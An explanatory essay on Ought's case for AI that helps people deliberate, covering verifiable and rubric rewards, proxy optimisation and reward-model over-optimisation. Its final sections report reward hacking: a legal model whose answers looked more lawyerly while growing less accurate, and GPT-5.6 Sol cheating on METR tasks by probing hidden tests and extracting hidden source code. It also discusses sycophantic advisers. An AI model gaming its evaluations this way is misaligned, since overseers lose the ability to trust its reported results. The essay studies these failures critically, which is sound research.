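# Using AI to help people decide what they ought to do

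## The argument and where it came from

Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems do what people want, argue that developers should deliberately build AI that helps people decide what they ought to do. The decision may be personal, such as whether to have an operation or change jobs, or one for a whole society, such as what to do about nuclear weapons. The argument begins with machine learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from data or from trial and error instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Machine learning works best with a clear measure of success, and nobody has a good measure of whether a person decided well. Ought, a non-profit research group that Andreas Stuhlmüller cofounded, built its work around this problem.

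### An adviser who works for a rating

Stuhlmüller opened a 2019 talk, whose written version is Ought's *Delegating open-ended cognitive work*, with the example of a person who wears glasses and is wondering whether to have laser eye surgery. A good answer depends on the risks and costs of the operation, but also on what this person prefers and how heavily they weigh one kind of reason against another. Doctors could advise on the medicine and former patients on what living with the result is like. Stuhlmüller expected that machines would eventually be able to answer such questions better than any human.

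Suppose, though, that the advisers care only about the rating this person gives their answers, which might set a human adviser's fee or be the number an AI system is trained to increase. One adviser says no, because the risk of complications outweighs the benefits. Another says yes, because over ten years the surgery will pay for itself in avoided costs and saved time. The person went to advisers because they know more, and so can't check all of their reasoning. Waiting doesn't help much either, since the outcome may take years to show and may be hard to interpret. The person therefore rates how good the answer looks today. An adviser who wants only the rating has no reason to find out anything that won't show in the answer, and has a reason to give a confident wrong answer if it would please the person more than a hesitant right one.

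This is unfair to most doctors. Stuhlmüller made the assumption on purpose, because a method that takes less for granted about advisers' motives should work on a wider range of advisers. The assumption also describes fairly closely how developers train some AI systems. In *reinforcement learning*, a training program adjusts a system's behaviour so that it earns a higher score, called the reward. A *language model*, an AI system that has learned from large amounts of text to answer questions and carry out tasks in words, can be trained this way with people's ratings as the reward. A system that searches for whatever scores highest on a given measure is an *optimiser*, and the measure is its *objective*. When developers cannot measure what people care about, they often use a measurable objective instead, called a *proxy*. The rating in the eye-surgery case is a proxy for good advice.

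Some questions have answers that are easy to check. Players can find out who won a game of Go by counting the territory on the board, a company can see whether its revenue went up, and a bookseller can see whether Bob paid for the book. Stuhlmüller contrasted these with similar-sounding tasks, such as designing a great board game, raising the value that a company creates for society, or finding a book that will help Bob. Someone has to work out what "great" or "help" means before anyone can succeed at these tasks, and the answer may differ from person to person. A question is *open-ended* in this sense if answering it includes working out what a good answer would be. Whether to have the surgery is such a question, and it calls for *deliberation*, which means thinking through reasons, facts and values to decide what to do or what to want.

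### The six premises

Stuhlmüller and his colleagues made the case in pieces, in texts that span about a decade. The list below combines those pieces.

1. Machine learning improves fastest where success is cheap to measure.
2. Deciding what one ought to do is not a task of that kind.
3. The power to pursue goals therefore outgrows people's ability to choose them, and optimisers pursue proxies instead.
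4. The harm from pursuing proxies grows as optimisers become more capable.
5. AI can help people deliberate, and people who had this help would choose better.
6. Developers will not build enough such help by default, and a deliberate effort to build it does more good than harm.

The claims about measurement come almost directly from *Our Mission*, the page explaining Ought's purpose. Ought expected machine learning to reshape every area of life with clear metrics and plenty of data, "probably mostly for the better", including automated trading, translation, self-driving cars and tools for programmers. It was much less sure that machine learning would help anyone understand why some countries prosper while others fail, or help a person become who they want to be. The game of Go has rules, recorded games and a winner, but when a machine supports someone's thinking, it isn't clear what the task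 is, i.e. which part the person should do and which part the machine should do. Data are scarce because most thinking happens inside people's heads. Rewards come late and rarely, because people value thinking mainly for the plans and ideas it leads to. Ought expected machine learning to be of some use here, since it can find patterns in any data, including data that bear on these questions, but doubted that it would help as much as it would with driving cars.

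Unequal progress does no harm by itself. A society with superb self-driving cars and mediocre advice could be no worse advised than before. The argument for danger also needs the premise that people will give open-ended jobs to optimisers anyway, using a proxy for what they want. Stuhlmüller thought that this was already happening in 2019. His example was Facebook's news feed, which can optimise the time people spend on a page but not the value they get from it. He was more guarded about the future, saying that this gap "could become more problematic" as machine learning affects society more. The premise that harm grows with capability is a firmer version of that remark, based on the idea that a stronger optimiser finds more ways to raise a rating without giving good advice.

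The fifth premise moves the argument from the problem to a remedy, and it depends on facts about people as much as on facts about machines. Ought gave both immediate and very long-term reasons for wanting better thinking. People answer questions such as what to do with their lives using poor information and weak plans, and experts are expensive, do not exist for every topic and have little time for each case. Some social conflicts might give way to cooperation if each side understood its own values and the other's. In the long run, humanity may have an enormous future to make choices about. These are reasons to value good deliberation, but they do not show that AI could supply it or that people would then choose better. Ought also offered little support for the value of reflection itself beyond the observation that reflecting on options and plans tends to help. Philipp Koralus, a philosopher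 at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He thinks modern life has multiplied people's opportunities and, with them, the questions people must settle to use those opportunities. He expects AI to speed this up, so that people will increasingly need AI agents to help them make choices, and even to notice which choices they face. Even if he is right that people will need this help, that is not evidence that the help will be good.

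The last premise contains two claims, and a person could easily accept one without the other. The first is that the help will not arrive by itself. When Ought announced $3.8 million in donations, it wrote that there were many pressures to build AI that optimises quick, plentiful signals such as retweets and video views, and that it is harder to build AI that helps people find the answers they would give if they had more time to think. This is plausible, though it is better evidence about the incentives of 2020 than about what customers might pay for later. Stuhlmüller has kept the question open. In Elicit's *Will We Get Wise Enough Fast Enough?*, based on a talk he gave in October 2025 as head of the research-assistant company, he asked his audience to consider whether such tools would "just happen automatically as a result of AI progress". He added that he did not want to work on the idea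 if it was wrong.

The other claim is that the effort does more good than harm, and Ought's readers questioned it. In a public question session in August 2022, one reader asked whether an AI that can plan its way through complicated, vague problems was exactly the thing to fear, and pointed out that good reasoning is also useful for designing military robots. Ought's staff replied that a tool made for one job will seldom do another as well as a tool made for that other job. That seems right for a chess program but, as the reader more or less said, it is less convincing for a tool whose purpose is reasoning in general.

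### From paid conversations to a research group

Stuhlmüller came to the problem from cognitive science. *Andreas Stuhlmüller*, a biographical page for the Foresight Institute, lists a doctorate at MIT with the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum and research at Stanford with Noah Goodman. In 2016 he wrote a technical report on what he called dialog markets, an idea that became an early plan for Ought.

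Ought's *Dialog Markets* describes a planned mobile app in which a person could ask a question such as "How can I find a better job?" and have what felt like an ordinary chat. A shared workspace behind the chat would hold plain-language notes on the conversation so far, considerations to weigh and things to look into. Human helpers and programs written by outside programmers would edit these notes for pay. The person asking could pledge money, and a market mechanism would divide it among the contributors according to how much each had helped. Every edit would also become training data, so that machines could take over more of the work as they improved.

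Dividing the payments was the hard part. Judging a small contribution can cost more than the contribution is worth, and it isn't obvious how to value one. Ought proposed judging contributions only occasionally, but in great depth, and using machine learning to predict the value of the rest. Each deep judgement would take place in a new conversation on the question "How much should we pay for this contribution?", with the same helpers, programs and payments. The app therefore had the same difficulty as the eye-surgery patient. Someone has to reward help without being well placed to tell good help from bad, and bringing in more helpers to decide only works if their help is good.

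Ought planned for so much human labour because it expected machine learning to remain limited "for many years" in true language understanding and deep reasoning. That forecast now looks wrong, since a language model can discuss a career or an operation at length without human help. But the difficulty about rewards did not depend on the forecast, and a fluent adviser may make it worse, because good and bad answers are harder to tell apart when both are fluent.

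In May 2018 the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $525,000 to Ought for general support. Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2018)* describes Ought as a new organisation with a mission to "leverage machine learning to help people think". Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who advised Open Philanthropy, also made his own grant. Together, the two grants were meant to let Ought hire up to three people and to support its work for one to three years. Open Philanthropy followed with $1,000,000 in 2019 and $1,593,333 in 2020.

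The grant page also records Stuhlmüller's belief that people will ultimately use AI to deliberate and make wise decisions. This is slightly at odds with the sixth premise, because if it will happen anyway, it is unclear why anyone should set up an organisation to bring it about. The dialog-markets plan contains an answer, under which "not enough by default" means "not soon enough". Infrastructure takes years to build, and Ought wanted it to be ready when the advances in machine learning came, so that those advances would help people with their hardest problems from the start.

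### A worry that grew stronger

Ought later restated its mission as automating and scaling open-ended reasoning, so that future advances would help with reflection as much as with tasks that have clear short-term outcomes. Neither wording goes as far as the third premise, that power outgrows direction. Someone who believed only what Ought wrote would fear a missed opportunity. On its homepage, Ought predicted that machine learning would transform any area with abundant data and easily measurable objectives, and then asked, "But will it make us wiser?" On its mission page, it wrote about measurable objectives and thinking, and warned that "some important areas may fall behind".

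In the 2022 question session, Ought described a darker fear, that AI systems would be capable of sophisticated planning but people would not know how to use them for well-aimed thinking about vague, complicated problems. Stuhlmüller put the concern most strongly in the 2025 talk. In the text that Elicit published, he described the bad outcome as a world where "our ability to do stuff outpaces our ability to understand and steer". He had in mind a scenario in which AI begins to do AI research, progress accelerates, and people may have only six to twelve months before superintelligence, i.e. AI far beyond human ability. Long stretches of reinforcement learning against easily read metrics add to the danger, because the metrics can look good while nobody knows what the system did to raise them. Even here he spoke of understanding and steering, which is broader than choosing goals and telling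 a machine what they are.

Researchers can test the mild claim by comparing how fast machine learning improves on tasks where success is easy to measure and on tasks where it is not. To test the strong claim, they would have to compare the growth of people's power with the growth of their judgement, and there is no obvious scale for measuring both.

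## Why machine learning advances fastest where success can be measured

Ought's argument begins with the claims that machine learning improves fastest where success is easy to measure, and that success at deciding what one ought to do is hard to measure. Stuhlmüller made both claims in 2019, when few people had ever asked a language model a question, so most of the evidence for and against them has appeared since.

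### Closed and open-ended tasks

Stuhlmüller calls a task *closed* if anyone can easily check whether it has been completed. Raising a company's revenue and selling Bob a book are closed tasks. Raising the company's value to society and finding a book that will help Bob are open-ended. Two people who agree about all the consequences of what a company does may still disagree about which of them are good, and even a year later it may be unclear whether the book made any difference to Bob.

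These examples involve two different obstacles. The first is that some results take a long time to check. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives the example of a diet of only bison and broccoli, which takes a moment to propose and years to test. People broadly agree on what it would mean for the diet to work, so a researcher with enough time and money could find out whether it does. The second obstacle is that some tasks have no agreed standard of success, and people would not settle on one just by waiting. Laser eye surgery involves both obstacles, because complications may appear late and only the patient can say how much a life without glasses is worth to them.

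Of the three things that Ought found missing for thinking, namely a defined task, data and a clear objective, the first is now partly in place. Ordinary chat turned out to work well enough for very many people, though it leaves open which part of the thinking the person should do. The data problem has also shrunk, because people have written down a great deal of their reasoning in letters, forums and advice columns, and language models have learned from it. (The reasons people write down may not be the ones that moved them, so this is only a partial answer.)

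There is still no objective for training a system to think well. Ought also considered the algorithms of the time unsuitable for this, because the rewards of good thinking are rare and come late.

### Training with an answer key

A *verifiable reward* is one that a reliable check can compute, such as a comparison with a known answer or a set of tests for a computer program. Training a language model with such rewards goes roughly like this:

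1. A developer collects problems with known answers.
2. The model writes several answers to the same problem, say 16, with some randomness so that the answers differ.
3. A program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it matches the known answer and 0 if it does not.
4. The training program compares each reward with the average for the group. It then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that answers with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.
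5. The cycle repeats with other problems, many thousands of times.

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the average reward is 0.25. Each right answer is 0.75 above the average and each wrong one is 0.25 below it, so the model shifts toward whatever the four right answers had in common. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem, so a check helps only when the model sometimes succeeds.

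The check has to be fast because there are so many answers to mark. With 20,000 problems and 16 answers to each, a single pass produces 320,000 answers. A doctor who spent five minutes on each would need about thirteen working years to mark them, whereas a program can mark short mathematical answers almost instantly. The check also has to be reliable because training reinforces whatever earns the reward, including wrong answers that pass the check. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) names mathematics and programming as the main uses of the method for language models, and says its usefulness depends on having a true answer to check against.

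Wei turned this into a general rule, which he calls verifier's law. The ease of training AI to do a task, he wrote in 2025, is "proportional to how verifiable the task is". He lists five properties that make a task verifiable: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely matches the solution's real quality, and solutions can be ranked by quality. Training on such a task can go through many rounds of adjustment, each using a lot of information. Wei also points out that people can make a task more verifiable beforehand, for example by writing an answer key or a thorough set of tests.

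The explanation is convincing, but Wei's evidence for the rule is weaker than it looks. He observes that most AI benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) are easy to verify, and that AI has so far solved most of them. He also says that a hard-to-verify benchmark would struggle to become popular. If so, benchmark results cover almost only easily checked tasks, and progress on other tasks could be slow, or fast but unmeasured.

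### Written criteria as rewards

Since 2025, researchers have tried to extend this kind of training to questions without an answer key. They usually use a *rubric*, a list of what a good answer should contain, and a second language model that marks answers against it. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang et al., 2025) tried this on medicine and science. For each question, a strong model read a reference answer and wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria, each labelled essential, important, optional or a pitfall. A smaller model then wrote 16 answers to each question, a grader model marked them, and the training program adjusted the smaller model as it would with verifiable rewards.

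In one version, the reward is the total weight of the criteria that an answer meets, divided by the total weight of all criteria. A rubric for the eye-surgery question might have four criteria: the answer gives the risk of complications (essential, weight 1.0), compares costs over ten years (important, 0.7), describes the recovery (optional, 0.3) and avoids false certainty (pitfall, 0.9). An answer that does everything except compare costs earns 2.2 out of 2.9, or about 0.76. Checking for an exact match with a known answer is equivalent to using a rubric with one criterion. With partial credit, two imperfect answers can earn different rewards, so the model can learn from a question that it never answers perfectly.

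Another version, in which the grader read the whole rubric and gave a single mark from 1 to 10, did better. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics by physicians, it produced scores up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than training on a grader's marks without a rubric. In a further test on 1,000 of those conversations, a model trained without rubrics or reference answers scored 23.9%. Rubrics that a model wrote without seeing a reference answer raised this to 32.0%, and rubrics based on reference answers raised it to 35.9%. So about two thirds of the gain needed no expert's answer, presumably because the model that wrote the rubrics already knew a fair amount of medicine. Results were worse when Gunjal and colleagues used one generic rubric for every question, because it missed what mattered in each case.

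Others have since taken up the approach. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of work on rubrics, describes a system that gathers criteria for each question from the web. It also describes an experiment in which combining verifiable rewards for closed problems with rubric rewards for open-ended ones worked better than using either alone. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) draw on subject experts and address the problem of rare, late rewards by aiming for "dense" ones, which give a model feedback more often than a single judgment of the outcome would.

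This work makes the line between closed and open-ended tasks less fixed than it looked in 2019. But whoever writes a rubric has already done the open-ended part by choosing the criteria and their weights. Physicians can do this for much of medicine because they largely agree on what a good answer to a patient contains. They could require any answer about eye surgery to state the risks, but they could not specify how heavily a particular patient should weigh a small risk to their sight against the nuisance of glasses. A high score on HealthBench means that an answer met physicians' criteria, which doesn't show that a patient chose well.

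### Have language models overtaken the argument?

Someone could reasonably object that the measurement problem doesn't matter here, because general-purpose language models already discuss life choices with enormous numbers of people without anyone having solved it. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations with Claude, the company's language model, from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. In roughly 38,000 of these, or 6%, people asked what they should do in their own lives, such as whether to take a job or move across the world. The count leaves out requests for facts or general opinions. Health and careers each made up about a quarter of the 38,000, followed by relationships and money. In Marketplace's *What are people using AI chatbots for* (2025), the Harvard economist David Deming, who co-wrote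 a study of ChatGPT that OpenAI published, names "practical guidance" as ChatGPT's biggest use, although that category also includes things like workout plans.

The objection succeeds against Stuhlmüller's strongest claim. In the spoken version of his talk, he said that machine learning could at the time "only solve closed-end problems". That description does not fit a system that talks someone through a job offer. In his written notes, which he said he probably endorsed more, he allowed for a second case, in which people "can easily provide feedback on the desired outputs". This fairly describes how developers later used people's ratings to train chat models. He did not foresee how much of the models' ability would be there before they were trained on any ratings.

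The ability came from training on a task where success is very easy to measure. A language model first learns by predicting the next word in existing text, which always contains the right answer. Predicting the next line of an advice column well takes some grasp of how people weigh a decision. So the objection is compatible with the claim that machine learning does best where success is easy to measure, but it weakens the argument Ought based on that claim. If training on measurable tasks also produces skill at unmeasurable ones, there may be no need for a special effort to build AI that helps people think. That depends largely on how well skill at the unmeasurable tasks keeps pace with skill at the measurable ones.

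### Mathematics against work that people judge as a whole

Mathematics shows how fast progress can be when answers are easy to check. Tier 4 is the hardest set of problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of original problems by expert mathematicians. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* explains that a model submits a short program that returns its answer, and gets one point if the answer is correct and none otherwise. In July 2025, Grok 4 scored 2%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, although connection errors affected 8 of the 48 problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports a score of 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. By September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claimed 98% for the company's newest model.

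OpenAI reported that last figure itself, and it also paid for the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 problems in the earlier private set. That access does not seem to have helped GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those Epoch held back. Epoch also corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed 7 in June 2026. The first and last scores therefore come from different versions of the test, but 19 changed problems are too few to explain a rise from 2% to 98%.

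AI can still do badly on tasks where success can be checked perfectly. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős and required solutions in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify a proof. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% with a budget of $300 per problem. Wei's rule covers only tasks that are possible to solve, and these conjectures may be too hard for now. Because difficulty also matters, a low score on an open-ended task is not by itself evidence that the lack of a measure caused it.

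A fairer comparison would score the same work both ways, and METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has done this with software. For its *Research Update* (2025), METR gave 18 real tasks from two software projects to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model's code passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time. METR then read 15 of the submissions in full and judged that none was fit to use as it stood. Even the four that had passed the tests had problems such as missing tests of their own or poor documentation, and METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each one.

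METR's second comparison, *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), was larger and better controlled. Four maintainers of well-known software projects reviewed 296 proposed changes from five models, along with changes by human programmers that the projects had accepted. The maintainers weren't told which changes were the work of AI. They approved only 68% of the human programmers' changes, so METR adjusted the models' scores for this inconsistency. After the adjustment, the models still scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests. The models had only one attempt, without the feedback that human programmers usually get, and METR does not claim that the gap is a fundamental limit.

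In the same data, the models' scores with the maintainers rose more slowly than their scores on the tests, by 9.6 percentage points a year (standard error 5.5). When METR included only models that had been the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1), which is no evidence of a difference. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so the trend since then is unknown.

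*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested AI on work further from anything that a test suite could mark. The researchers took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference and gave each question to an AI agent, a language model that can operate a computer and carry on a long task by itself. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and additional computing power to produce a paper of their own. The researchers who wrote the original papers then marked the results.

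The agents did almost all of the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing faulty computing set-ups. Nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. But the papers scored 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents' first ideas resembled those of the original authors, and the agents dropped the most ambitious of these after small, weak tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The set-up's built-in AI reviewer repeatedly rejected the drafts, often for the same faults the human experts later found, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

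Kirgis and colleagues take this as a sign that current models may be better at recognising weak research than at producing good research. If so, a model could grade research and supply the missing reward, a possibility METR also raised in 2025. But both papers were bad, so nobody knows whether the AI reviewer would have recognised a good one.

Two papers are a small sample, and the markers knew that an AI had written them. The core team also discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into superintelligence. Repeating one question with GPT-5.6 Sol produced much the same result. The length of the task is unlikely to fully explain the results, since an agent in an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers built and released an iPhone app on its own. However, GPT-6 Astra is newer than both of the models they used, so part of the contrast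 with its mathematics score may reflect a few months of progress in AI.

Together, these results support a weaker claim than the one Ought started with. AI systems do markedly better on work that a program can check than on work that a person has to judge as a whole, and there is a good explanation for this. They plausibly also improve faster on work that a program can check, and the gains in mathematics are consistent with this, but the only direct comparison of speeds is inconclusive.

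The claim that there is no easy measure of deciding well has held up better. Experts can read a research paper and say whether it is good, but there may be nobody who can do the same for a choice between two careers. Anthropic's training of Claude for personal guidance may be the closest anyone has come to a measure. Claude wrote two responses to each of several invented relationship problems, and a separate copy of the model graded how well they followed the company's written principles. Anthropic was trying to reduce *sycophancy*, an AI system's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The new model was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor in relationship conversations, though Anthropic cannot say how much of this was due to the training. A grader can look for sycophancy in a transcript, but sycophancy is only one part of bad advice, and the transcript doesn't show whether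 Claude changed anyone's mind or whom they would have asked instead. Anthropic lists what good guidance is among the questions it has not answered.

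## What it means to specify a goal, and what happens when a substitute is optimised

A developer who cannot measure good guidance can still train an AI adviser, but only on a substitute measure. The case for better deliberation assumes that optimisers will pursue such substitutes, and that the harm from this grows as they become more capable. People often summarise the worry as "nobody can specify what humans want", but that can mean several different problems, and help with deliberation would address only some of them.

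### Three meanings of "we cannot specify our goals"

*Goal specification* means deciding what an AI system should aim at and conveying that aim to the system. The eye-surgery patient could fail at this in three ways.

The patient may know what they want but be unable to write it down, because it depends on more conditions than anyone could list. For example, they would put up with dry eyes for a month, but not for a year unless they could then drive at night without glasses.

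Even if the patient specifies the goal well enough, the system may pursue something else. For example, an AI adviser trained on ratings may optimise for high ratings even when instructed to put the patient first.

Or the patient may not know what they would want if they thought about it properly. Perhaps they have never asked themselves whether they mind the glasses or only a remark someone once made about them. A system that did exactly what they asked would arrange an operation they would have called off after a week's thought.

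Better deliberation helps most when people don't know what they would want. It helps somewhat with writing a goal down, since some of the conditions people leave out are ones they haven't thought of. It does much less to make an AI system pursue the goal people gave it, though people who judge answers more carefully do give better feedback in training. Developers also have to get the AI that helps people deliberate to pursue the right goal. An adviser that pursues high ratings instead is no safer when its advice is about values.

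### Why a gap between proxy and value can be harmless

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It doesn't specify how much people lose by targeting the measure, which depends on the kind of error in it.

Let U be an answer's true value to the patient and e the error in the patient's rating, so the rating is V = U + e. Suppose U and e are independent and each follows the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An adviser drafts ten answers and gives the patient the one with the highest V.

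1. The variances of independent quantities add up, so V has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2.
2. The highest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.54 on average, so the winning V is about 1.54 × √2 = 2.18 on average.
3. U and e contribute equally to the variance of V, so on average half of any rating is true value. In symbols, E[U | V = v] = v/2. The winning answer therefore has an expected U of about 1.09.

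With 1,000 drafts, the highest draw is 3.24 on average, which gives a V of about 4.58 and a U of about 2.29.

The gap between rating and value has grown from 1.09 to 2.29, but the value has grown just as much. The patient gets half the value that the rating predicted, and is still better off with the adviser who searched harder. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) prove more generally that if true value and error are independent and normal, expected true value keeps rising with the proxy, at a rate equal to true value's share of the total variance. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) adds a simpler case, in which the proxy overrates every answer by the same amount. It still ranks the answers correctly, so no amount of searching with it does harm.

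So the premise that harm grows with capability depends on proxies having errors of a particular kind, such as large errors on rare answers, rather than just being imperfect. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers. A good one and a mediocre one, with true values of 0.9 and 0.6, each turn up 49% of the time. A bad one, with a true value of 0.4, turns up 2% of the time. The reward is a weighted average of the true value (60%) and an irrelevant score (40%) on which the bad answer does extremely well. This gives rewards of 0.62 for the good answer, 0.48 for the mediocre one and 0.64 for the bad one. If a system drafts several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, the averages are as follows.

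| Answers drafted | Average reward | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

With four drafts, the system mostly avoids the mediocre answer. With a hundred, it has an 87% chance of drafting the bad answer at least once, and it picks that answer whenever it appears among the drafts. With nineteen or more drafts, the patient would do better with an answer chosen at random. A developer who tested this reward on a handful of answers would probably find nothing wrong, because the reward ranks the two common answers correctly.

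### What the proxy leaves out

A proxy can also go wrong because it is incomplete. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) starts from the observations that people care about more things than they can list for a machine and that resources are limited. In one example, the designers of a system that recommends content care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the overall value is the sum of the levels of these four attributes. The squares of the levels can add up to at most 100, which amounts to sharing out 100 units of attention, where an attribute that gets x units reaches a level of √x. The designers put only revenue and engagement in the proxy, since community well-being in particular is extremely hard to measure.

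Suppose the system starts with 4 units each on revenue and engagement and 46 each on diversity and well-being. The levels are 2, 2, 6.8 and 6.8, for a total of 17.6. As the system moves units toward revenue and engagement, the total rises until each attribute has 25 units and the total is 20. The proxy is then 10 and can still rise, so the system keeps moving units. If no attribute can fall below zero, the system ends with 50 units each on revenue and engagement and none on diversity or well-being. The proxy and the total are then both 14.1, which leaves the total lower than at the start.

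Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that whenever such a process settles down, every attribute outside the proxy ends at its minimum. This happens to diversity even if nobody designs the system to reduce it, because any resources still devoted to diversity could raise the proxy instead. They point out that the minimum need not be terrible. The loss grows without limit only if pushing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or bad on balance, and some omitted attribute can fall very low. If both conditions hold, the loss eventually occurs whichever attributes the designers list and whichever optimiser they use.

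An adviser's effort is also a limited resource, and the patient's rating leaves out any checking that doesn't show in the answer. But advice about one operation can only get so bad, and the theorem is more worrying for systems that act on the world at large.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, people can prevent the loss by regularly revising the proxy to list the attributes that matter most at that point. Each round then improves things, provided the system wastes no resources and doesn't change the world faster than people can react. People need to deliberate so that they notice when something, such as diversity, has become scarce. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the human always notices, but real people often won't.

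Even a small mistake about what matters can stop a system from reaching its goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a system that can wait in a state that is useful only as a route to its goal. Reaching the goal brings a large reward, followed by a very long spell with no chance of another. If the proxy reward wrongly includes a twentieth of that amount for waiting, the system gets the highest average reward by waiting for ever. Similarly, someone who wants savings only to buy a house, but who rewards a system a little for the savings themselves, could end up with a lot of money and no house. People can distinguish means from ends by thinking, so deliberation might well prevent this failure.

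### Over-optimisation in trained models

Gao and colleagues looked for these effects in language models. Developers who train on human preferences usually begin with a *reward model*, which learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer a person would prefer. Its predictions then serve as the reward. Because human choices are expensive, Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in place of people, and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimised a language model to score well on the smaller ones, either by keeping the highest-scoring of n answers or by reinforcement learning.

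The scores from the small reward models kept climbing, while the true scores rose, peaked and fell. When the researchers kept the best of n answers, the true score closely followed the formula

R = d(α − βd).

Here d measures how far the selected answers have moved from what the model would otherwise write (it is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The constant α reflects how much a little optimisation helps, and β how quickly the proxy breaks down. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back where it started at d = α/β. In the bell-curve example, true value grows almost in proportion to d, which is about 1.18 for ten drafts and 2.43 for 1,000, so β is close to zero. Gao and colleagues chose their formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers and then tested it successfully on searches of up to 60,000.

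These experiments only partly support the premise that harm grows with capability. Past the peak, more optimisation made the answers worse, but a larger language model was not more prone to this. The true score peaked at almost the same d for models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and the gap between the proxy and true scores was also almost the same. Two sizes are limited evidence, and Gao and colleagues warned that the pattern might not hold for a model that could deliberately manipulate its reward, which theirs could not. Still, "more capable" can mean better at the task or more heavily optimised for the proxy, and only the second did harm in these experiments.

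Later work has found the same decline elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports it for methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found that, with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons to train the reward model, the best attainable true score rose roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, although a plain logarithm fitted about as well in several of their tests. Either way, the growth is very slow. On the simplest reading of the square-root formula, doubling the gain that a thousand comparisons support would take about a trillion comparisons. Optimising harder than the comparisons can support risks lowering the true score. Developers can collect fresh feedback and retrain the reward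 model, but according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), each round gains less than the one before.

Aouad and colleagues also used a model as the judge, one with 70 billion parameters. Both experiments therefore treated the judge's verdicts as correct by definition. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out another source of error, in which people choose answers that only appear to match what they want. That may well be the larger error for the eye-surgery patient.

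### Reward hacking in 2026

*Reward hacking* is behaviour that earns a high reward in a way the designers did not want. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a case close to the eye-surgery example, in which a language model for legal reasoning was trained on a proxy reward. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, the proxy rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%. After training, the researchers tested the model on 320 questions that had not been used in training. It got 141 wrong that it had previously got right, and corrected only 4 earlier mistakes. Its answers had also become 86 words longer on average, with more citations and more legal phrasing. A score for how lawyerly they looked rose from 0.84 to 0.98, and a client who couldn't check the law might have thought the answers had improved.

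METR (2026) encountered reward hacking while estimating the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits bugs in the test or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol planted code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same set-up, though it thinks the wording of the instructions can affect the rate.

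The estimated time horizon is 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. If METR excludes the attempts that involved cheating, the estimate is 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400. METR considers none of these figures robust, but it could calculate the lowest one because someone had decided in advance what counted as solving each task. Nobody has set such a standard for advice on whether to have an operation. Someone who relied on ratings to evaluate advisers would be like someone who had only the 270-hour figure and didn't know it included cheating.

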